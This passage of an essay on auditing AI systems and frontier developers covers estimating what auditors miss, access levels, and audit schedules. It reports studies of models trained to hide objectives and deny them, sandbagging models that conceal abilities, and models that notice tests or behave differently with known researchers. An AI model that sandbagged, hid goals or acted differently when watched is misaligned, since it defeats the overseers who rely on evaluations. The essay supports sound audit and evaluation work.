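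The denominator, h − φ, is the same difference that weakens deterrence when auditors penalise compliant companies. As it approaches zero, the reviewer does little better than guessing and the corrected estimate becomes very unstable. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this difference can also vary a lot between the systems under review. For one judge, it was 0.38 when grading one model's answers to biology questions, but only 0.09 when grading another's. Applying the judge's error rates from one model to both can reverse their ranking and produce a confidence interval that excludes the true value. Lee and colleagues showed that reusing error rates is safe if the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct. Fiedler's results suggest that auditors should check this condition for each company's system before reusing them.

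### Planted violations

The most direct way to measure sensitivity is to plant violations and count how many the auditors find. The auditors must not know which cases are planted, and the planted cases should resemble real ones. If auditors find 16 of 20, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 92%. If they find 80 of 100, the interval narrows to 71% to 87%.

The main weakness of planted cases is that people can plant only the kinds of violation they have thought of, and planting more cases does not remove it. Exercises in which auditors examine deliberately flawed models have the same weakness.

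Tests should also cover the whole path from detecting a problem to acting on it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 test conversations, human review confirmed 23 defects, but the automatic release check flagged none of the conversations. By the rule of three, the check's sensitivity to such defects was probably below 3/23, or 13%. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model that graded them recorded suspected bugs in 125, but the release check responded only to technical failures and a few fixed rules, so these notes had no effect. Testing only the grader would have given a much higher detection rate than the whole system achieved.

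The Rogan–Gladen formula is also useless when there are no flags because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it then returns zero or a negative number regardless of how many defects there are.

### Two teams and the problems neither finds

Auditors can estimate what they miss without planting anything if two teams examine the same system separately. Suppose team A finds 20 problems, team B finds 15, and 6 are on both lists. Team B found 6 of A's 20, or 30%. If A's list is a fair sample of all the problems, B finds about 30% of everything, so its 15 problems imply a total of 15/0.3 = 50. In general,

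total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 problems, so they missed about 21 of the estimated 50. That total is rough, because it would have been 75 with an overlap of 4 and 33 with an overlap of 9. The Chapman estimate, a version for small numbers, adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which gives 47 here. Ecologists use the method to count animals by catching, marking and recatching them. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces its use for software defects to work by Eick and colleagues, who treated each inspector's finds as one catch.

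Shared blind spots make the estimated total too low. If there were 50 further problems in a part of the system where neither team thinks to look, the counts would still be 20, 15 and 6, and the formula would still give 50. But the true total would be 100, and the teams' combined sensitivity would be 29% instead of 58%. Problems that are easy for everyone to find also lower the estimated total, because they increase the overlap.

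In Zhang and colleagues' study, two annotators independently checked 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. The formula gives a total of about 17 defective conversations, only one more than the annotators found between them. But they read the same transcripts with the same list of defect types, so 17 is better treated as a minimum.

Teams with different specialities bias the estimated total upwards. *"Not Used Elsewhere"* describes an earlier experiment that searched for citations automatically, once by label and once by name. Authors need only one of the two, so each search is likely to miss citations that the other finds, and the small overlap makes the estimated total too large. An auditor who wants a cautious estimate should therefore prefer teams with different methods and treat the result as closer to a maximum. *Estimating the agent actions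 that no log recorded* (2026) applies the method to AI agents, using incomplete logs in place of teams, but so far only on synthetic data.

### Random audits as a baseline

Regulators usually audit the companies they suspect most, so they learn little about the rest unless they also audit some companies at random. Suppose a regulator uses a risk score to pick 200 of 1,000 lenders for audit. It also audits 300 lenders at random and finds 30 violators, 18 of whom the risk score would have picked. The average lender's chance of a targeted audit is 20%, but a violator's is about 60%, and Becker's condition should use the violator's figure. The remaining violators, roughly 40%, face no targeted audit, and if they know this, the 60% average does not deter them.

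The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of individual tax returns for research. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Closing the gap* (2007) describes the main benefit as learning whom to pick for ordinary audits. The programme is expensive, and the sample has shrunk from about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 to an expected 4,000 a year, according to *Tax Gap* (2024) by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

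Random selection doesn't make auditors better at detecting noncompliance. Erard notes in *Compliance Measurement and Workload Selection with Operational Audit Data* that an older programme with about 50,000 returns still needed a substantial correction for what examiners missed. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* found that random audits from 2006 to 2013 missed most sophisticated evasion through offshore intermediaries and pass-through businesses.

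### Detection-controlled estimation

The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a way to estimate missed violations from differences between inspectors. He applied it to more than a thousand inspections of US nuclear plants in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989) and set out the general method in *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990). The method uses one equation for how likely a given company or taxpayer is to commit a violation and another for how likely the inspector is to find it.

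Suppose three examiners with similar caseloads find violations in 10%, 20% and 30% of their cases. Since the cases are alike, the differences must come from the examiners. If the third examiner finds every violation, the true violation rate is 30%, and the average examiner finds two-thirds of violations. If the third examiner finds only three-quarters, the true rate is 40% and the average examiner finds half. The method also assumes that examiners report no false violations, since otherwise the examiner with the highest rate may be the most suspicious rather than the best at finding violations.

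In *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (1991), Feinstein applied the method to US tax audits for 1982 and 1985. In each year, 43 examiners had handled at least 15 cases, and he estimated a separate detection rate for each of them. The average examiner found about half of the evasion, so estimated total evasion was 1.94 times the detected amount for 1982 and 1.96 times for 1985, give or take 0.4 to 0.5.

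The IRS already had its own multipliers, mostly from a 1976 study in which examiners with extra information about taxpayers' income re-examined some returns. For 1987, Feinstein's method gave an estimate of $83.7 billion in total unpaid tax, and the IRS's gave $84.9 billion. Agreement between such different methods is decent evidence for both, although both could still miss some of the same unpaid tax.

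The IRS has used detection-controlled estimation in its figures for tax year 2001 onward. According to GAO, the method raised the estimate of tax that individuals failed to report in 2014 to 2016 from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. The correction was proportionally larger for people who run their own businesses, from $34 billion to $80 billion, which implies that examiners found about 43% of the tax these taxpayers failed to report. A regulator should likewise expect sensitivity to differ between kinds of violation. A single average will overstate the risk of detection for the violations that are hardest to find.

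The method's weak point is its benchmark detection rate. Audit results show only how common violations are multiplied by how often examiners find them, so many violations with poor detection can look the same as few violations with good detection. Buechel and Muehlheusser make the same point about detection statistics in general in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*. Feinstein's estimates depended on assumptions about the shape of the two equations, and the detection rate of his best examiners ranged from about 75% to over 90%, depending on the model. He suggested giving a set of reference cases to outstanding examiners to establish the absolute detection rate.

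In a recent IRS pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers and ordinary examiners separately looked for potential problems in returns with incomes above $30 million. The specialists generally picked out different problems than the ordinary examiners did. If every ordinary examiner misses a problem, even the best one's results won't reveal it.

Detection-controlled estimation could work for hiring tools or credit scores, where a few dozen auditors might each examine many similar systems. It is of little use for auditing frontier developers, because there are too few of them to give each auditor a caseload. But AI auditors have an advantage over tax examiners, because a second team can run new tests on an exact copy of the model.

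### Rare catastrophes

The rule of three requires a very large number of tests when a single failure is intolerable. A model that answers a million requests a day and fails once in a million will fail once a day on average. Ruling out that failure rate with 95% confidence takes three million test answers without a failure, all checked by a reviewer who misses nothing.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the highest risk in a large set of requests by extrapolating from a much smaller one. For each test request, they estimated the probability that the model would respond with the harmful behaviour, even if it usually refused. They took the ten highest probabilities, put them on a suitable scale, and fitted a line showing how they rise with the number of requests. They then extended the line to predict the highest probability in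 the larger set. When they used 900 requests to make predictions for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

A tenfold error is small for this kind of forecast but large for a release decision. The largest sets were at most a thousand times the size of the test sets, while a popular model may receive billions of requests. The forecasts also depend on future requests resembling the test requests, and Jones and colleagues didn't study users who change their approach when a request fails. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request without hostile intent could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

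There are hardly any catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. If ten frontier developers operated for ten years without one, the rule of three would exclude only rates above 3% per developer per year. At that rate, there would be about a one-in-four chance each year of a catastrophe at one or more of the ten. Auditors therefore have to measure more frequent events, such as skipped tests or dangerous answers in trials, for which they can estimate the probability that an audit detects them. How much each skipped test adds to the risk of catastrophe remains a matter of judgement.

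### Companies that adapt to the audit

Companies may make violations harder to find, and none of these methods accounts for that. Heyes (1994) cites extensive anecdotal evidence that firms in the United States and elsewhere made their activities harder for environmental inspectors to examine. A higher fine also gives companies more reason to conceal violations, so sensitivity may fall as the penalty rises. If it does, a regulator that relies on sensitivity measured under the old fine will overestimate deterrence under the new one.

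AI systems offer new ways to evade detection. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists several from earlier research: a company can give fair-looking explanations for unfair decisions, hand over a biased sample as evidence, or answer an auditor's queries differently from ordinary ones. The paper adds collusion between the auditor and the company. A model may also detect a test without the company's help.

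Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much room a company has if it learns which cases the auditor checked. In their model, the auditor approves a system after checking its decisions on B people. The company may then deploy a different system, provided that it gives the same answers for those B people. Fairness here means equal approval rates in two groups. To widen the gap, the company would approve everyone it had refused in the favoured group and refuse everyone it had approved in the other. If there are N such people, and the larger group has S members, the company can always increase the gap by at least

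(N − B) / S

If each group has 1,000 applicants and the audited system approves half of each, N is 1,000 and the gap is zero. After the auditor checks 200 well-chosen applicants, the company can still open a gap of 800/1,000, or 80 percentage points. The auditor would have to check 1,000 of the 2,000 applicants to rule out any increase.

This is a worst case that assumes a system flexible enough to memorise any pattern of answers. A gap of 80 points would also be obvious from the bank's overall approval rates. In experiments with ordinary classifiers on three datasets, companies had less room to manipulate the audit than in the theory, but they still had some. Choosing the audit cases cleverly helped in those experiments, but Verma and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no strategy based on queries alone can beat random sampling if the models are sufficiently flexible.

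The order of events matters a great deal in this model because the company sees the auditor's sample before it acts. If the auditor draws the sample from decisions the bank has already made, the bank can't tailor its behaviour to the sample, and the ordinary sampling formulas apply again. This requires records that are complete and genuine. Auditors can check them against a source the company doesn't control, such as the applicants, or against prior knowledge of what the answers should look like. Verma and colleagues note that such knowledge helps under certain conditions if the auditor keeps it private, but not if it is public. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes designing audits that withstand advanced manipulation as an open problem.

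### From a range to an audit rate

Because of these uncertainties, a regulator should use a range for sensitivity instead of a single figure. Suppose auditors found 16 of 20 planted violations, which gives a confidence interval of 58% to 92%. Suppose also that experts think up to half of real violations may be of kinds that were not planted and that the audit would miss. The low end of the range is then half of 58%, or 29%.

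In the earlier example, a developer saves $2 million by skipping tests and faces a $20 million fine. Becker's condition requires these audit rates:

| Assumed sensitivity | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|
| 92% | 11% |
| 80% (the planted-violation result) | 12.5% |
| 58% | 17% |
| 29% | 34% |

A regulator that relied on the 80% figure would audit one developer in eight each year. If the true sensitivity were 29%, the expected penalty would be 0.125 × 0.29 × $20 million, or $725,000, and a developer would save far more than that by skipping the tests.

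Setting the audit rate too low can do more harm than setting it too high. At $100,000 per audit, raising the rate from 12.5% to 34% costs about $22,000 per developer a year, and it adds to the burden on developers and the risk of wrongful fines. But if the rate is too low, every developer with the same incentives may skip its tests. When a violation would do great harm, the regulator should set the rate by assuming a sensitivity near the low end of the estimated range. When the harm is small, it can assume a value closer to the middle. Deterrence also depends on what developers believe, because a developer that thinks auditors find little won't be deterred even if they find a lot. Publishing the results of planted-violation tests would help if the auditors did well, but could invite violations if they did poorly.

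Sometimes the low end of the sensitivity estimate is so low that no audit rate is enough. At 5% sensitivity, the developer in the example would need two audits a year, each with an independent chance of finding the violation, but repeated audits by the same methods tend to miss the same things. The regulator would do better to spend the money on a second team with different methods, or to require the test results before release.

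## What auditors can find with different kinds of access

How many violations an auditor finds depends partly on what the company lets the auditor see. If a developer skips its safety tests, the model's answers won't show it, so an auditor who can only send the model requests has about zero chance of detecting the violation. An auditor who can read the test records and question the staff may find it within a day. If a model hides a dangerous ability, however, the records may show nothing wrong, and an auditor may be more likely to find the ability by sending the model requests.

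### From queries to internal records

In early 2024, outside audits of the leading models were voluntary, and as far as the public knew, auditors could do little more than prompt the models and read the answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this was not enough, and they sorted access into types that the field still uses.

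With "black-box" access, an auditor can only query the system, either by running sets of test questions or by writing requests designed to provoke a bad answer. This works well for the loan system, since unequal approval rates show up in the outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and carries fewer risks than deeper access. But queries can only prove the failures they trigger. They also test the model and its filters together, so a model may look safe because a filter blocks dangerous requests. Someone who stole the model's weights could run it without that filter.

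"White-box" access lets the auditor examine the weights and the activations, which are the numbers the model computes while it handles a request, and also train the model further. This makes three kinds of test possible:

- **Computed attacks.** The auditor can calculate which changes to a request push the model towards a failure, where a black-box auditor has to guess. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who computed them on open models and then tried them on the closed ones.
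- **Further training.** Safety training often hides an ability without removing it, and a small number of new examples can bring it back. An auditor who can retrain the model can find out what a thief, or a customer with permission to fine-tune, could get from it.
- **Reading the internals.** Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. Queries can turn up examples of it but can't show that it never happens. If the activations contain nothing that distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, the model can hardly be tailoring its answers to them. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that the methods for reading activations were imperfect.

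"Grey-box" access lies between black-box and white-box. The auditor might see, for example, the probability the model gave to each possible next word.

Casper and colleagues define "outside-the-box" access as access to everything around the model, including its training data, code, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. An auditor can check whether the training data contained the test questions, which would inflate the model's scores. Researchers with access to widely used image and text collections found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Documents can show whether the people who rated a model's answers were unrepresentative. They can also show which risks the developer has already tested, so that the auditor can concentrate on the others. An auditor needs access to records and staff to establish whether a developer followed its own procedures,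 which is the subject of the Illinois audit.

### Searching for a planted flaw

Researchers have tested how much access helps auditors by training a flaw into a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model trained to exploit faults in the way its answers were scored, and to conceal this. Three of four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed could only query the model, while the other three had its weights and training data. This fits the argument for deeper access, but the experiment covered only one flaw and four teams. With so few teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 30% to 95%.

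Human teams are scarce, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a bias towards Russia's interests in policy discussions or a habit of faking solutions to impossible coding problems. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditing agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if at least one was correct.

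With ordinary chat the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second model to write many different fragments of text, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format. This needs no access to the model's internals, although public chat products don't normally allow it. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models and hurt with others, and none did as well overall as the best query-based tools. An activation tool meant to make models more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%, because it often made them report faults they didn't have and the agent spent effort on these false leads.

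The experiment compared tools more than levels of access, so the result weakens the case for white-box access less than it appears to. An auditor with the weights can still use every query-based method. The agent also used its tools poorly, never trying a simple text-completion tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The best tool varied with the flaw. For a model that was selectively sceptical of AI regulation, one tool that put activations into words raised the agent's successes from 1 in 16 to 14 in 16, about as many as with the best query-based tools. For a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, none of the tools that used activations helped.

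The agent's success depended as much on how the researchers planted the flaw as on which tools it had. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models that learned the behaviour from written descriptions and had milder training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on models that learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confession, and on those models no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows whether real flaws in frontier models are more like those in the first group or the second.

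If such a behaviour were itself the violation, these rates could serve as the sensitivity in Becker's condition. With a gain of $2 million and a fine of $20 million, the condition requires an audit rate of 17% at a sensitivity of 58%, 28% at 35.5%, and 45% at 22.2%. Even these figures overstate the auditor's ability. Every model in the set had a flaw, so the experiment couldn't measure false positives, and an auditor who gives a regulator ten suspicions, at least nine of them wrong, hasn't proved a violation.

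### Innocent models that look guilty

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The exercise studied "sandbagging", where a model hides its true abilities in a test, and it did include models that were not sandbagging. If a release gate depends on a test for dangerous abilities, a sandbagging model could pass when it should fail.

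A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, meaning that they performed badly on certain tests despite having the ability to do better. They performed well if the request contained a password, which allowed the researchers to prove that the ability was there. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give any of the five odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. A blue team of similar size then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It could read transcripts, vary the requests and examine activations, but could not train the models. It classified only one of the five correctly, identifying one sandbagger but missing the other and wrongly labeling the remaining three as sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

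In the first phase, the blue team flagged innocent models more often than sandbagging ones. If real audits went that way, sandbagging would make a penalty less likely, so no fine would deter it. But five models are far too few to estimate such rates, as Taylor and colleagues stress, and their red team was trying hard to mislead. In an earlier trial, where the red team made only a token effort, transcripts and varied requests mostly exposed the sandbagging models, though one went undetected.

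Training was more useful for measuring a model's abilities than for detecting sandbagging. When the researchers trained each sandbagger on a single correct demonstration of the test task, its full performance returned. The same training also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so a better score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. But an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model is can use the higher score, whatever the reason for it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models in this way before relying on test results. They add that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that hides its abilities because of goals it acquired in training.

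Tools that read a model's activations can miss flaws they share with that model. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises work by Fornasiere and colleagues, who built such tools from models with a planted fixation, one on Italian food and another on military submarines. Each tool caught the other's fixation in a model but was poor at detecting its own. An auditor who builds a tool from the model under examination may therefore miss that model's flaws, and there may be no version without those flaws to build from instead.

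### Models that notice they are being tested

The sampling formulas assume that a system behaves in the audit as it does in use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives reason to doubt this for the newest models. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

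A model that suspects it is being tested may not change its behaviour, and auditors only have a problem if it does. But when a model suspects a test in 96% of cases, they have few other cases to compare with. Suppose, as a worst case, that a model breaks a rule in 1% of its answers when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. In an audit of 300 answers, it would give only about 12 without suspecting a test. The chance of seeing a violation would then be 11%, compared with 95% if the model never suspected a test.

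A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal that it suspects a test. In May 2026 Anthropic published a tool that translates activations into readable text. According to Robo Rhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026), the tool found signs that Claude suspected a test in 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark and in 16% of a test involving destructive actions, but in under 1% of real sessions. None of these signs appeared in the written reasoning, so an auditor without access to activations would have counted no cases. The translations are a model's interpretation of the activations, so the percentages are only as reliable as the tool.

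Models can also behave differently depending on who appears to be asking. In August 2026, the research lab Transluce published *user awareness in frontier models*, which compares how models treat ordinary users and recognised AI researchers. Claude's confidence fell by 5 percentage points with one well-known researcher, nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for the general population. It was also 7.3 points less likely to consider her borderline requests suspicious. The study covered 24 models from six families, and every family was less confident with her. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mentioned the user's identity or a possible test in less than 2% of their reasoning, but their behaviour shifted significantly.

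The shifts are modest, and they don't all make a model look safer. Even so, an audit under the auditors' own names may measure how the model treats auditors rather than how it treats ordinary users. Anonymous accounts would help, and so would samples from logs of real use, although logs only contain situations that have already arisen. To learn how a model would act when given an unusual opportunity to do harm, an auditor still has to stage the situation.

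### What reviewers could conclude about Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), an assessment of the company's own models, argued that severe misalignment the company had failed to notice was very unlikely. One limitation it listed was that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk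 if there were one.

That doubt matters more than the agreement, because a reassuring result is hardly evidence if the method would produce a low risk estimate whether the true risk was low or high. Anthropic's conclusion may well be right, but in that case it rests on what the models can't do, and that support weakens as models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal version of the report to work from and described their review as relatively lightweight. Still, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's check.

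METR had much more access for a second review in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), because the company shared extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and it found that the report had understated the acceleration. The two reviews dealt with different risks, so comparing them doesn't cleanly show what access adds. Still, they suggest that a reviewer with only the company's own account can question its reasoning but has trouble correcting its facts.

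### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor could see. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a 2026 proposal for audits of frontier developers, grade audits by their access, their duration and the kinds of error they can rule out.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Can find | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps in documentation | Any intentional concealment |
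| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems; logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any decision | Most concealment and large hidden training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
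| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, tamper-evident logs, checks of hardware and surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-1 audit supports a conclusion about one system, while audits at higher levels support progressively fuller conclusions about the whole company. The proposal warns against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part they examined but wrong about the company. For example, a developer may control its public chatbot well while its staff use a more capable internal model with broader permissions, or it may loosen a filter a week after the audit. At AAL-2 the auditor therefore checks that the model under examination is the one in use, and at AAL-3 automated monitoring checks for later changes.

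An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for example by rerunning some of the developer's tests to check the reported results. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor would have a good chance of noticing that a developer had reported results for tests it never ran. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible.

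Its rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. Two or three AAL-1 audits might therefore cost as much as one AAL-2 audit, but they are a poor substitute for it when the goal is to find concealed violations.

The levels describe confidence in words, and nobody has measured what share of hidden violations an audit finds at any of them. "Moderate assurance" might mean finding 30% or 80%. Exercises with planted flaws could measure this share for examinations of models, but testing reviews of records and interviews the same way would require a company willing to plant false entries in its own files.

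### Security, trade secrets and secure access

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. A leak could give competitors expensive research, and stolen weights would let criminals or hostile states run a model without safeguards. Each additional person with access increases the risk of leaks and theft. Google also argued, when it lobbied the EU over the draft AI Act in 2021, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Developers also have an obvious interest in keeping auditors from finding faults.

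Much of the security argument against giving auditors access is an objection to giving them a copy of the model, which they rarely need. Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which an auditor can run almost any analysis while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In another arrangement, the auditor writes tests on a mock model and the developer runs them on the real one. Neither arrangement is fully secure, because some combinations of internal data would allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights, so someone has to settle disputes about which requests are safe.

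Auditors can also work on the developer's premises, in a secure room with full access. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities on similar terms. Contracts and professional rules can penalize leaks by auditors, as they do in finance. Casper and colleagues think such measures could reduce the risk to about the level posed by the developer's own employees. Employees may be the greater danger to trade secrets, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

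The auditor has secrets to protect too, above all the test questions. In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) reported a test that protected both sides' secrets, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI examined Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unused questions from an established safety test. Both sides first approved the code, and the hardware confirmed that the approved code was running. The questions and model weights, both encrypted, then went into a sealed computing environment at Google, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private questions.

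This removes much of the conflict between secrecy and testing, at least for queries to a small model. The model may still recognise a test, and the auditor still needs the company's cooperation to get access to training data, records and staff. Under the AAL proposal, auditors would treat an unjustified refusal as a finding in itself and draw adverse conclusions from it, as financial auditors do when a client withholds evidence. A developer that refused without justification could therefore not get a clean report.

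## How often to audit, and what triggers an audit

The longer the time between audits, the longer a violation can last before anyone finds it. A regulator can work out a sensible interval by weighing the cost of an audit against the harm that an undetected violation does.

### The interval that costs least

Suppose an auditor comes every T years, at a cost of c per audit. Violations arise at a rate of r a year, and each one does harm h for every year it stays undetected. If the auditor finds every violation, the average violation lasts half an interval, because it is as likely to start just after an audit as just before one. Audits and undetected harm together cost, per year,

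c/T + r × h × T/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2c / (r × h))

If an audit costs $500,000, a developer falls into violation once every two years (r = 0.5), and the harm is $20 million a year (for example, a 2% annual chance of a $1 billion catastrophe), the best interval between audits is √0.1 years, or about 3.8 months.

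Real auditors miss things. If an audit has sensitivity s, a violation survives (1 − s)/s audits on average before one finds it, and each miss adds a full interval. The expected delay becomes T × (1/s − 1/2), and the best interval is

T = √(c / (r × h × (1/s − 1/2)))

When audits find half of violations, the expected delay is 1.5T and the best interval in the example falls to about 2.2 months.

| Interval | Yearly cost if audits find every violation | Yearly cost if audits find half |
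|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $5.5 million | $15.5 million |
| 6 months | $3.5 million | $8.5 million |
| 3.8 months | $3.2 million | $6.3 million |
| 2.2 months | $3.7 million | $5.5 million |
| 1 month | $6.4 million | $7.3 million |

The cost changes little near its minimum. An audit interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the cost by only 25%, and a regulator would have to misjudge the harm h by a factor of four to be that far off. This helps because nobody knows h to better than a factor of four for most uses of AI.

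A better audit can be worth more than a more frequent one. An audit that costs $1 million and finds 90% of violations should take place about every 4.9 months, for a total cost of $4.9 million a year, compared with $5.5 million for the cheaper audit that finds half.

The formula also assumes that each audit has a new chance of finding violations the last one missed. If the auditor's methods can never detect half of all violations, no schedule will reveal that half, and only the other half should count in r. The best interval then lengthens to 5.4 months. So before responding to low sensitivity with more audits, a regulator needs to know whether auditors miss violations by chance or because their methods can't detect them.

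The formula treats r as fixed, which suits violations that come from neglect or gradual drift. Becker's condition applies to deliberate violations. A developer might save $2 million a year by breaking a rule and face a $20 million fine, with a 50% chance of detection at each audit. It would save $10 million in five years, which equals the expected fine from one audit, so an audit every five years would be just enough to deter it. In this example, limiting the harm from accidental violations takes far more audits than deterring deliberate ones.

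### Known dates and surprise visits

That conclusion fails if the developer can break the rule between audits and comply in time for each one. For example, if it needs a month to return to compliance and is audited every January, it can break the rule for eleven months of the year and still pass every audit.

Surprise audits prevent this, but they leave accidental violations undetected for longer. If audits come completely at random, with an average gap of T, the expected wait for the next audit is always T. That is twice the average wait with fixed dates, because a violation is more likely to start in a long gap than in a short one. In the example with perfect audits, the best average interval drops to 2.7 months and the yearly cost rises from $3.2 million to $4.5 million.

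A compromise is to hold one audit in each period, on a random date. The expected wait for the next audit is then 7/12 of the period, only a sixth longer than with fixed dates. But a company audited early in the period knows it won't be audited again until the next period begins. The regulator can deal with this by keeping some chance of a second audit in the same period.

Surprise matters less when the auditor has genuine records of past conduct, since a full year of logs can reveal a violation that stopped a month before the visit. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without independent verification and records made at the time. Unannounced audits are most useful for catching conduct that leaves no trace, such as staff switching off a safety filter without logging it.

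Auditors also can't easily surprise a frontier developer with a full audit, because it takes weeks or months of interviews and document review. But they can test a public product on any day from an ordinary customer account, without telling the developer.

### Audits after an event, and continuous checks

Some audits happen after an event, such as a new model, a changed safeguard, an accident or a complaint, rather than on a fixed schedule. Others run all the time, usually as automated checks on a sample of outputs.

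| Timing | Finds best | Tends to miss | How a company can prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Neglect and gaps in a period's records | Unrecorded violations that stop before the visit | Clean up in advance |
| Random date | Violations that a company would suspend for an announced audit | Problems that begin early in a long gap | Only by concealing violations all year |
| After an event | Faults that arrive with a new model or cause an incident | Slow drift, and changes that nobody reports | Describe a major change as minor |
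| Continuous | Measurable faults in outputs | Whatever the monitor doesn't measure | Learn what the monitor measures and satisfy only that |

Event-triggered audits can greatly reduce the need for scheduled ones. Suppose 80% of the violations in the example begin with a change to the model, and an audit at each change finds them all. The remaining violations arise only once in ten years, so the best interval between scheduled audits lengthens from 3.8 to 8.5 months.

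Continuous checks cost little per check once they are running, so T can be close to zero for the faults they can detect, but they don't help with other faults. The automatic release check on the coffee brand's chatbot flagged none of the defective conversations, and running it every hour wouldn't have helped.

Each of these methods covers a weakness of another, so most of the laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 combine at least two.

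### The schedules in law and in bills

In Illinois, a large frontier developer must have an outside audit every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. As Levi and colleagues explain, it must also review its safety framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons. The developer must also publish a report on the risks of each new or substantially modified model, but it writes that report itself.

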